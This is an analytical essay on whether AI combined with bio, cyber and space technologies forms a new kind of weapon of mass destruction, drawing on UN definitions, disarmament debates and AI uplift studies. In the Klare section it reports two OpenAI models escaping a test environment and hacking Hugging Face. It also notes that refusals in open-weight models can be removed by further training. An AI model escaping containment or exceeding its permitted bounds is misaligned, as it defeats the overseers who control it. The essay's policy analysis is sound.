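# Whether artificial intelligence combined with biotechnology, cyber and space technologies creates a new class of weapon of mass destruction

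## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction, and what would make one new?

Since 1948, the United Nations has used "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) to mean a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or any later weapon with comparable destructive effect. Some disarmament diplomats and researchers now argue that the list of four is out of date because artificial intelligence (AI), combined with bioengineering, cyber operations and space systems, could produce weapons that kill on the same scale but fit none of the four categories. Critics reply that AI only makes the known weapons easier to obtain or use, and that existing treaties already forbid those weapons.

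People in this dispute tend to conflate whether the danger of mass killing is growing with whether the weapon is of a new kind. The two questions can have different answers. A cheap recipe for an old nerve agent would increase the danger without adding a new kind of weapon. A novel ray weapon that existed only as one prototype might count as a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, even though it would endanger hardly anyone. Deciding whether a weapon is of a new kind requires a definition, and several exist.

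### The 1948 definition

The phrase is older than the atomic bomb. Cosmo Gordon Lang, the Archbishop of Canterbury, spoke in 1937 of "new weapons of mass destruction" with the wars in Spain and China in mind, and he meant ordinary bombing from the air. After Hiroshima, diplomats attached the phrase to atomic weapons. The first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work for the elimination of atomic weapons and others adaptable to mass destruction. A second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, took the remaining weapons and soon needed to know where its business ended. In August 1948 it settled the boundary by listing what lay outside its remit:

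- atomic explosive weapons;
- radioactive material weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion (the "dirty bomb" is the usual modern example);
- lethal chemical weapons;
- lethal biological weapons;
- any weapon developed in the future whose characteristics are "comparable in destructive effect" to those of the atomic bomb or the other weapons on the list.

The definition began as a way to divide work between two committees. Those committees no longer exist, but UN resolutions on new WMD still use the definition.

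The word "lethal" in the definition excludes tear gas. "Developed in the future" excludes high explosives and incendiaries, however many people they kill, because armies already had them in 1948. "Characteristics" refers to the weapon itself, so one unusually bloody attack with a rifle does not make the rifle a WMD.

Any claim about AI depends entirely on the clause on future weapons, which is also the vaguest. A new weapon must be comparable to those already listed, but their effects have varied widely. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people at Hiroshima by the end of 1945, while sarin, a lethal chemical weapon, killed little more than a dozen when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. On a literal reading, a new weapon need only match the weakest one on the list. A more sensible reading compares what the weapons could do when used by a capable attacker, which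 sets a higher standard but no numerical threshold. "Destructive" is also vague. It must cover killing as well as physical damage, because biological weapons don't destroy buildings. It is unclear from the text whether an attack that ruined an economy but killed few people would count.

To qualify under this clause, a weapon must therefore fall outside the four named categories, date from after 1948, and have effects on a similar scale to theirs. In nearly eighty years, governments have not agreed that any weapon qualifies.

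### Rival definitions, and the cases that split them

Outside the UN, usage of the term has diverged. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, traced the term through disarmament negotiations, US national security policy, Soviet and Russian military doctrine, and American political discussion. He found several competing definitions with different consequences for policy. Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, has also forecast that the definition will still be uncertain and controversial in 2030, and that analysts will have more and more reason to doubt the category's value.

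Under the simplest alternative definition, any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon is a WMD, however many people it could kill. This is easy to apply, but it includes a poisoned letter that could kill one person and excludes any new kind of weapon. Another definition is based on casualties, so any weapon that can kill very many people is a WMD, whatever it is made of. This is closer to why people worry about such weapons, but there is no agreed threshold, and the toll of an attack depends on wind, crowding and hospitals as much as on the weapon.

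The US Defense Department has combined the two. Its definition, which Franklin (2019) quotes from a military publication in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, covers CBRN weapons only if they are capable of a high order of destruction or of mass casualties. It excludes the means of transporting or propelling a weapon if that means is separable from the weapon. This exclusion bears directly on AI because a better missile is not part of the WMD it carries, and guidance software that an operator can move from one missile to another would presumably not be either.

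American criminal law defines the term far more broadly. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2020) makes it a crime to use a WMD without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. It covers weapons designed or intended to cause death or serious injury through toxic chemicals; weapons involving a biological agent, toxin or vector; weapons designed to release dangerous radiation; and any "destructive device". That last term comes from firearms law, where it includes bombs, grenades, mines and all but very small rockets. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so even a hand grenade counts as a WMD in a US federal court.

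Two attacks show how much these definitions differ. In the first, on 15 April 2013, two brothers set off two home-made pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The FBI's criminal complaint described a pressure-cooker bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, and in 2015 a jury convicted the surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, of using one. The bombs clearly met the statute's definition, but they met none of the others above, because they held ordinary explosive, a technology far older than 1948, and three deaths are not mass casualties.

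The other attack is the American firebombing of Tokyo on the night of 9 to 10 March 1945. Some 280 bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on a city built largely of wood. The fires burned about 16 square miles and killed, by the usual estimates, between 80,000 and 100,000 people, probably more than the atomic bomb killed at Nagasaki. A definition based on casualties would have to include this attack, which is close to what Lang had in mind in 1937. The 1948 definition does not, because incendiary bombs are not in any of its four categories and were not new. The agent-based definitions also exclude it. Under the US statute, each bomb would be a destructive device, though a government's own air force would plead lawful authority.

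The Tokyo raid also shows that the casualty test depends on what counts as one weapon. The small firebombs that did most of the damage weighed under three kilograms each. A single one might have burned down a house, but the raid as a whole killed on a mass scale. The definitions don't settle whether the weapon was the bomblet, the aircraft or the whole fleet. The same problem arises with any weapon made of many small, cheap parts acting together.

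A government can evidently also extend the label by decree, without any new mechanism of harm. On 15 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), that calls illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and puts a lethal dose at two milligrams. Jacobson (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, notes that no US president had classified a narcotic this way before, and that Trump exaggerated when he put annual US deaths from the drug at up to 300,000. FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), a brief from a Washington research institute, puts the 2024 figure at a little over 48,000. Bombing a city could kill as many people, but these deaths built up over a year of separate sales by dealers who mostly had no wish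 to kill their customers, so it is hard to see the drug as a weapon at all.

### The Soviet attempt to ban new weapons in advance

The Soviet Union made the most serious effort to define a *new* WMD. On 23 September 1975 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the UN General Assembly to consider a ban on developing and manufacturing "new types" and "new systems" of WMD. In his letter, circulated as *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975), he warned that science could now produce weapons even more dangerous than nuclear ones. He named none of them, and the attached draft agreement left the list blank, with a note that negotiators would fill it in later.

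The General Assembly responded on 11 December with a resolution that had the Soviet draft annexed (United Nations, 1975). Talks then moved to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, a forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament. By February 1977 the Soviet government had accepted that it ought to define what it wanted to ban. Its attempted definition is in a memorandum in the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1977).

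The memorandum defines a new *type* of weapon as one that works on "qualitatively new principles of action", which may lie in its method of use, its targets or the nature of its impact. Its examples are rays that damage blood and the contents of cells, infrasound that injures internal organs or alters behaviour, and genetic weapons that interfere with heredity. A new *system* uses a scientific principle already in use, but new technical elements, either for combat or for support, make the weapon more dangerous. The example is nuclear weapons carried on transport spacecraft.

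The distinction between a new type of weapon and a new delivery system is useful but imprecise. A new "method of use" is enough to make a new type, yet a new delivery system also changes the method of use. An advocate could therefore classify a nuclear-armed spacecraft as either.

In August 1977 the Soviet delegation tabled a revised draft with a proper definition. It covered future weapons with an effect similar to or greater than that of known WMD, whether the underlying science was still to be discovered or was already known and had not yet been applied "severally or jointly" to such weapons. Those three words are the nearest thing in the early record to the present argument about AI. They mean that a combination of familiar technologies could count as new, provided that the result was as destructive as the weapons already on the list. An annex then gave what it called an approximate list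 of banned technologies:

- radiological weapons that work without an explosion;
- devices that injure living things with beams of charged or neutral particles;
- infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear;
- electromagnetic radiation directed at living targets.

The list is odd because it opens with radioactive material weapons, which had been in the UN definition since 1948 and so were not new in the UN's sense. It also leaves out genetic weapons, which the February memorandum had mentioned. Enforcement was weak, since the draft provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could consult the other party and then complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

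Western governments objected that they could not verify a ban on weapons nobody could describe. They preferred to deal with each new weapon once it had been identified. The two sides compromised in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Special Session of the General Assembly on Disarmament*, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 30 June 1978. Paragraph 77 calls for effective measures to prevent the emergence of new types of WMD "based on new scientific principles and achievements", and for efforts towards prohibiting new types and systems, as the Soviet Union wanted. It also allows for specific agreements on particular weapons "which may be identified", as Western governments preferred, and calls for the question to stay under continuing review. The paragraph is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

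The review has continued through a long series of UN resolutions without producing a treaty. Paragraph 76 of the same document called for a convention on radiological weapons, the best understood of the four technologies, but states never concluded one. No state is known to have fielded an infrasound, particle-beam or electromagnetic weapon that can kill thousands of people. The list was a poor forecast of the next fifty years, which diplomats drawing up similar lists today might bear in mind.

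### Three senses of "new class"

When somebody calls a weapon a "new class" of WMD, they may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest claim is that the weapon is a *new means of harm*, one that kills on a mass scale by a mechanism outside the four recognised categories. An advocate must show that the victims die from something other than a nuclear explosion, radiation, poisoning or infection, and that the likely toll is comparable with that of the recognised weapons. A virus designed entirely by computer does not qualify, however strange its genome, because it kills by infection and is therefore a biological weapon. Malicious code that opened the gates of a dam above a city would come closer to qualifying, since the victims would drown, but the advocate would still have to show that the attack was feasible and would kill enough people. This is the only sense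 of "new" that depends on the 1948 clause on future weapons.

A more modest claim is that the weapon is a *new system*, a known weapon whose effect changes because of how someone guides it, delivers it or combines it with other technology. Testing this claim means comparing the same weapon with and without the added technology, against the same target and defences. Some improvement is normal in any arsenal, so the change matters only if it is large enough that existing defences, or existing assumptions about who can be reached, no longer hold. Legally, a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon that becomes more effective is still the WMD it was before. A conventional weapon that can kill on a mass scale because of better coordination, such as thousands of small explosive drones under common control, is harder to classify. It could count as a WMD only under the future clause, and only if one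 treats the swarm as a single weapon, which is the same problem the Tokyo firebombs raise.

The weakest claim is that the technology opens a *new route to an old weapon*, letting more people make or use something already recognised as a WMD. Researchers test this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. In the cleanest design, they give two groups of similar people the same task and the same time, but let only one group use the AI. A positive result is evidence of growing danger but not of a new kind of weapon, because the weapon was already on the 1948 list. Still, if a weapon that once required a state programme came within reach of a small group, that could matter more for public safety than anything new developed in a laboratory.

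The word *convergence* often appears in place of an argument for one of these claims. It means that separate technologies interact, so that advances in one change what another can do. Convergence is a cause, and identifying it does not establish whether the outcome is a new means of harm, a new system or only a shorter route.

### The AI systems in question

"AI" covers a good deal of software, and the systems that come up in this debate differ in what they could give a weapon-maker.

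A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. At sufficient scale, this training produces a program that can answer questions, write computer code and work through technical problems. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason in steps and refuse certain requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Someone who wants to build a weapon might turn to one as an expert tutor, to explain a method and suggest why an attempt failed. If a developer publishes the model's adjustable numbers (its "weights"), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and can often remove the refusals by further training.

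An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, inside a program that lets it act. The program supplies a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the controls of a laboratory instrument. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An operator can start many agents at once and let them divide the work. An agent may be able to carry out an entire cyber operation, because nearly everything in one happens on computers, but in biology it eventually needs a person or a robot to do the physical work.

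Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein structures and gene sequences, whereas language models learn mainly from text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its chain of amino acids. Other tools generate new designs. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, generates structures for proteins that do not exist in nature, and Evo, from the Arc Institute in California, generates stretches of DNA. These tools are *dual use*, meaning that they can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, because designing a medicine takes some of the same skills as designing a toxin. They also come closest to changing the weapon itself, rather than how many people can make it. But they produce only a sequence or a structure in a computer file. Somebody still has to make the molecule or organism and test whether it works as predicted, and many designs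 fail at that stage.

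## Who says the combination is a new kind of weapon, and what is their argument?

The case for a new kind of weapon is scattered over diplomats' speeches, short policy papers and one famous magazine article, and no single speaker sets out the whole of it. Pieced together, it has four premises:

1. AI raises what an attacker can do in each field, whether biology, cyber operations or space.
2. The fields reinforce one another, so progress in one makes an attack in another easier or more destructive.
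3. The harm that results can match the harm from a recognised WMD.
4. The weapon that results falls outside the four recognised categories.

If all four premises hold, the combination is a new WMD under the 1948 clause on future weapons. Premises 3 and 4 determine whether the clause applies, because it depends on scale and kind. Premises 1 and 2 explain why the question comes up now and why it concerns a combination. If cyber weapons satisfied premises 3 and 4 by themselves, the argument would not need to include biology or satellites.

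The argument works only if premises 3 and 4 are true of the same weapon. An engineered virus might kill as many people as a known WMD, as premise 3 requires, but it is a biological weapon and so does not meet premise 4. Malicious code meets premise 4 because it belongs to none of the four categories, but no code has yet killed on that scale. Citing the virus for premise 3 and the code for premise 4 therefore does not show that any single weapon meets both.

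### Bill Joy's "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of very small groups. Bill Joy, the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, insisted that he was not against technology. He said his unease began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots.

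In the twentieth century, Joy argued, nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological programmes tended to require large-scale activities. He was worried about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering), which he thought would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and saw it as an addition to WMD. Self-replication would make it worse because, unlike a bomb, an organism or robot that copies itself can keep spreading after its release with no more effort from the attacker.

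Joy outlined all four premises, with computing power in place of AI. He expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he thought the danger lay in combining that power with advances in genetics and the physical sciences.

But Joy's phrase blurs the fourth premise, because "knowledge-enabled" describes how an attacker gets the weapon, not how it kills. He recalled a novel in which a grieving molecular biologist creates a plague, and he thought it lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with home-made bombs, had been a mathematician instead. Such a plague would be an existing kind of weapon obtained in a new way. Only the self-replicating machines would have been a new means of harm, and in the quarter-century since, nobody has publicly shown one that can reproduce outside a laboratory.

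Joy was also fairly relaxed about computers. After 25 years of work on networks, he thought runaway copying in a computer network was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or bring down the network. Later advocates put cyberattacks near the centre of their case, arguing that whole societies had come to depend on these networks.

Joy pointed to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, as a model for a response. In a passage that Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes, he said even those had started about 15 years too late. Two decades after Joy made this point, a Pugwash official was among those who raised a version of his question with diplomats in Geneva.

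### The debate at the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament is a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties and decides by consensus. The Soviet initiative of 1975 remains on its agenda as item 5, which covers new types of WMD and new systems of such weapons. Belarus has persistently advocated for the item and regularly introduces a General Assembly resolution on the same subject.

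In June 2019 the Belarusian ambassador, Yury Ambrazevich, told the Conference that many researchers believed AI technologies might become "absolute" weapons of mass destruction. No speaker in these debates put the claim more strongly, but Ambrazevich attributed it to researchers he did not name. The wording comes from the UN Geneva office's press summary, which is marked as not being an official record and does not explain what would make such a weapon "absolute". Ambrazevich made more modest proposals, suggesting a mechanism to monitor how new science affects security and asking members to treat item 5 on an equal footing with nuclear disarmament.

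He returned to the subject in June 2021. According to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Thematic Discussion on New Types of Weapons*, he argued that "a whole new field of use of force" had emerged for the first time since nuclear weapons appeared, and that growing dependence on the internet was making the world more vulnerable. This claim is about where states may fight, not about a particular weapon or how many people it would kill. The air also became a new field of force in 1911, when Italian pilots dropped bombs by hand over Libya, but that didn't make aircraft WMD.

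Ambrazevich also repeated three proposals. The UN Secretary-General would report on the threats that new technologies pose to international security. The Conference would examine how individual states assess such risks, and perhaps draw common rules from their practice. It would also study national measures to stop non-state groups from acquiring WMD or achieving "comparable consequences" by other means. None of these proposals depends on whether AI is a WMD, which may be why he could put them to a body that needs every member's consent.

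He broadened the subject further in his closing remarks, complaining that there was no counterpart to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans biological weapons, for "outrageous lies" that led people to take to the streets and forced governments into decisions. Ten months earlier, mass protests had followed a disputed presidential election in Belarus. Some governments would benefit greatly from a category broad enough to include both anthrax and political speech.

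The fullest discussion took place between those two sessions, in September 2020, and Ambrazevich chaired it. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Thematic Plenary Discussion on New Weapons* reports the three panellists' statements at length.

Renata Dwan, then director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described three characteristics of emerging technologies in general. They are dual use, so civilian companies and non-state groups handle them as well as armies. Many are intangible, so an inspector cannot count copies of a program the way he or she can count missiles. They are also interconnected. Dwan said that part of the risk came from the interaction of several technologies, and that this increased "some of the destructive risks". This is about the clearest statement of the second premise. Her example was the point where cyber and digital technologies meet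 nuclear weapons. It supports the idea of interaction, but if a hacked warning system led to a nuclear launch, the weapon that killed people would still be a nuclear one. Dwan said that the three characteristics affected what people could understand as a WMD, but she did not say that any particular technology had become one.

Sergei Batsanov, director of the Geneva office of Pugwash, returned to the distinction between weapons and systems, saying that a weapon can stay the same while the system around it changes the nature of its impact. This is the middle sense of "new class", a new system. He then asked whether mass destruction should now be measured by the number of ruined cities or the number of dead, and suggested that "weapons of mass impact" might be a more accurate name, especially for chemical and biological weapons.

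The change of name is sensible enough for poison and disease, but for cyber weapons it makes the third premise easier to satisfy by changing what the premise means. Batsanov said that cyber weapons could cause "massive destruction and disorganization", and disorganisation is surely a kind of impact. If disorganisation is enough, an attack could qualify without killing anybody.

Batsanov thought a new category was possible, but he wanted diplomats to check the existing ones first. They would single out particular technologies, try to define them, see whether existing regimes already covered them, and perhaps make recommendations to those regimes. He asked, for example, whether the BWC would cover an attack on the human immune system that made ordinary microbes deadly. In the meantime, he would keep item 5 on the agenda.

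The third panellist, Jean-Marc Rickli, head of global risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, spoke in a personal capacity about scalability. An attacker with rifles needs a person behind each one, whereas software can direct many machines at once and can be copied at almost no cost. Rickli therefore expected the fastest development in cyber, where there were fewer obstacles. He also said that computing power had long doubled every 18 months, but that in the previous decade machine learning had cut the doubling time to three and a half months.

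Scalability is a reason to think that the third premise could come true, because it offers a path from small harms to large ones, but it is not enough on its own. A thousand copies of a program that disables office computers will disable many offices but kill few people, if any. The number of copies matters only if a single copy can do lethal damage and the targets do not share a defence that stops them all. Rickli was careful about the label. He reported that "some people" were urging governments to treat drone swarms as WMD, much as Ambrazevich had cited "many researchers" at a session the year before. Both speakers attributed the strongest claim to people who were not present.

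### Doubters in the same rooms

Kerstin Vignard, then UNIDIR's deputy director, spoke on the same panel as Ambrazevich in 2019. She accepted that strategic competition over AI was fierce, but said it was not about arms as such and was sceptical of the phrase "AI arms race". She was not there to rebut the claim about "absolute" weapons, but her point bears on it. If states compete over AI mainly as a general technology, like electricity or computing, then "AI" is too broad a category to be a weapon, and anyone who calls AI a weapon has to name the device or program they mean.

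Vignard thought that military AI outside weapon systems, such as decision-support tools and image-recognition software, deserved attention because it could create the kinds of instability that arms control usually addresses. She also worried about fabricated audio and video in a crisis, and suggested measures to slow escalation. These uses of AI make people with weapons more likely to use them by mistake, but do not kill anyone directly.

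Liana Fix, of the German foundation Körber-Stiftung, treated the technologies in much the same way on the 2021 panel she shared with Ambrazevich. She presented the findings of experts from the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany who had met over a year to discuss strategic stability. They feared that faster technology and more areas of competition would lead nuclear powers into a war that none had intended. They recommended measures that make sense whether or not a new class of WMD exists: hotlines, notification of planned missile launches, more time for leaders to decide, and a code of conduct against cyberattacks on nuclear warning and command systems.

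Other delegates disagreed about what to do. In 2020 some wanted a binding treaty against new types of WMD and thought the Conference was the best place to negotiate it. In 2021 one speaker warned against "unreasonable restrictions" on useful technology in the name of arms control. In a 2019 debate on new weapons, Iran, speaking for the Group of 21, a bloc of mostly developing countries, insisted that nuclear disarmament remained the highest priority.

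### Altmann, Waslekar's group and Klare

*Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, a careful technical survey by Altmann (2020), accepts nearly all of the argument but not its conclusion that the combination is a new kind of weapon. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies how to limit new weapons before armies deploy them, predicted a military revolution more fundamental than the one that brought precision weapons and networked sensors. He noted that generic technologies stimulate one another. For example, a 3D printer can make parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges or biological weapons, and an attacker can send the file for a part across the world as easily as any other data. He also thought that the worst cyberattacks could damage infrastructure with effects comparable to those of massive physical attacks.

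Altmann worried mainly about how little time there would be to respond to an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 33 minutes to fly 10,000 kilometres, whereas a cyberattack can take effect within seconds if the attacker has already planted the malicious code. Missiles fired from nearby drones would also arrive within seconds. If each side hands its response to automatic systems, those systems could escalate a false alarm before anyone had checked it. This is a strong argument that convergence makes war more dangerous, but it does not depend on convergence creating a new class of weapon.

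Altmann rejected the fourth premise outright for biology. He wrote that new biological warfare agents made by gene editing would "of course" violate the BWC, though the treaty has no means of verification and does little to stop non-state groups. He proposed separate arms control for each field, with a ban on autonomous weapons, a ban on space weapons, inspections for the BWC and at least some confidence-building measures for cyber forces. For generic technologies such as 3D printing, he would regulate the particular dangerous uses. A single treaty on "the combination" would first have to define it, and Altmann expected severe problems in defining and verifying limits on software alone.

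The boldest use of the WMD label comes from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank led by Sundeep Waslekar. In *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization*, Greminger, Matas and colleagues draw inspiration from a manifesto that six public figures, four of them Nobel peace laureates, launched in Normandy in June 2019. The paper's summary describes a call to save humankind from WMD "including nuclear, biological, genomic, chemical, and lethal autonomous weapons". It lists autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, as though governments had already agreed to classify them as WMD.

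Putting a weapon on the list does not show that it belongs there. Some autonomous weapons would carry an ordinary explosive charge and kill one person at a time, so including them needs a reason based on numbers, such as Rickli's scalability. The term "genomic" is also unclear. It could mean a germ with an edited genome, but that is a biological weapon and the word adds nothing. It could also mean a weapon that damages human genes directly, which would revive the idea of genetic weapons from the Soviet memorandum of 1977, and someone would have to show that such a weapon could work.

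Waslekar's group has made weaker claims elsewhere. Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) warns that AI models without adequate human control could "enable" WMD, or could trigger a nuclear war through the systems that advise commanders. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, focused on the second danger. None of the five biggest nuclear powers says it uses AI in its launch command, which he called "true but misleading" because they use it to detect threats and select targets. In both texts, AI makes a known weapon easier to obtain or more likely to be used. That may well be the greater danger, but it is a different claim from the one in the list.

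Michael Klare, an American writer on arms and war, argued in *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) that a superintelligent AI, meaning one at or beyond human intelligence, would be "a mathematical construct with its own aspirations and preferences" rather than a tool, and would owe its makers no loyalty. His main evidence was an incident that the AI company OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

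If Klare is right, the term WMD fits AI poorly, because the 1948 definition lists things that somebody uses, and an AI with aims of its own would be closer to a hostile army than to a bomb. The definition would still apply to whatever that AI used to kill people, so a pathogen would remain a biological weapon no matter who or what released it. The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence than Klare needs, because OpenAI had set the models to carry out complex cyberattacks as a test. An AI that goes beyond its permitted bounds while carrying out an assigned attack is dangerous, but it need not have interests of its own.

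Some people in the disarmament movement treat nuclear weapons and AI as separate subjects. Nuclear survivors, campaigners and technology specialists discussed both at a meeting in Assisi in October 2026. Asagiri (2026), in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint*, called them "two very different technologies". The recurring concern at the meeting was the transfer of decisions about human life from people to machines, which would be serious even if every weapon involved were of an existing kind.

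### Who accepts which premise

Many more people accept the first premise than the whole argument. In September 2026 Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, said that AI could make nuclear weapons and all other WMD much easier to produce. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported his remarks in a short Chinese-language item, *专家：人工智能可简化大规模杀伤性武器的制造过程* (2026). His claim is about an easier way to make existing kinds of weapon. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI's help as a credible concern. The attacks it discusses are also of existing kinds, namely cyber, biological or chemical.

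The table compares the main speakers on the four premises. It omits Klare, because he does not treat AI as a weapon, and Vignard and Fix, because they were making a different argument.

| Speaker | AI raises capability | Fields reinforce one another | Harm can match a WMD | Outside the four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes, through computing power | Yes | Yes | Only for self-replicating machines |
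| Ambrazevich | Yes | Yes | Cites unnamed researchers | Cites unnamed researchers |
| Dwan | Yes | Yes | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Batsanov | Yes | Touches on it | Yes, if "impact" is the test | Leaves open; check existing regimes |
| Rickli | Yes | Yes | Suggests it, through scale | Cites unnamed others, on drone swarms |
| Altmann | Yes | Yes | For the worst cyberattacks | No, for biology |
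| Greminger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Asserted for autonomous weapons |
| Stefanovich | Yes | Not addressed | Yes, with known weapons | Not addressed |

None of these speakers clearly holds all four premises about AI combined with biology, cyber and space. Joy comes closest, but discusses a different set of technologies. Greminger and colleagues apply the label without hesitation, but to autonomous weapons, which are only one part of the supposed combination. The case is weakest on space. Delegates in Geneva worried about an arms race in orbit, and Altmann worried about attacks on satellites, but neither is a way of killing large numbers of people on the ground.

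*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) defends the third premise for cyber alone. It calls AI agents built for cyberwar "a credible path to catastrophic risk", and its argument does not depend on biology or space. But it takes its definition of catastrophe from the jurist Richard Posner, who wrote of "enormous losses often having a large non-monetary component", and such losses need not be deaths. The paper proposes keeping these AI agents away from rogue groups, developing ways to disable them, and equipping power and water systems with backups that do not rely on computers.

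The best-known numbers are loose in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. On chemical and biological threats, it distinguishes between AI helping non-experts to make existing weapons and AI helping experts to make "more novel agents", though even the novel agents would belong to a recognised category of weapon.

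Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers what appears to be the same study. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-aided cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 21% over five years if companies and other organisations stay on their present course. The study counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The 21% therefore includes events that kill nobody, such as a cyberattack that causes $101 billion in losses. An attack as deadly as the Hiroshima bomb would not qualify by its death toll alone.

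## Does AI change what biological and chemical weapons can do, or only who can make them?

Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so disease can kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon without AI. AI could widen *access* to biological and chemical weapons, letting people make them who previously could not. It could also raise the *ceiling*, meaning the most harm such a weapon could do in the hands of a capable maker. Only a higher ceiling would change the weapons themselves, and even that would not necessarily make them a new kind of weapon.

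Researchers know much more about whether AI helps more people make these weapons than about whether it makes the weapons more harmful. They can test the first question safely by giving volunteers harmless materials and seeing how far they get. Testing the second directly would mean making a more harmful weapon, which the treaties forbid, so the evidence comes from computer predictions and from experiments on things that cannot hurt people.

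### What the models know and what novices can do

Language models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Götting and colleagues (2025) built the Virology Capabilities Test from practical problems that virologists learn to solve by experience and seldom write down. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

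The test covers less than those numbers suggest. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that it does not measure whether anyone succeeds in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's experiments. In the version described there, 172 of the 279 questions need images, so a developer that tests only text is reporting results for the other 107. A companion test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons, but it too is a test of knowledge.

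Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use by giving novices written biology tests. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so they evidently made some good answers worse.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring out small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive,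 assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no one was taught how to do the tasks, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

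The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which involved cells, DNA and the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did, however, do better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The strongest hint of an effect was in keeping cells alive, which 68.8% managed with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical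 task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have helped a good deal or slightly hindered people.

The trial may well have found no significant difference because it was too small to detect one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore fair evidence against a huge effect, but it does little to rule out a doubling.

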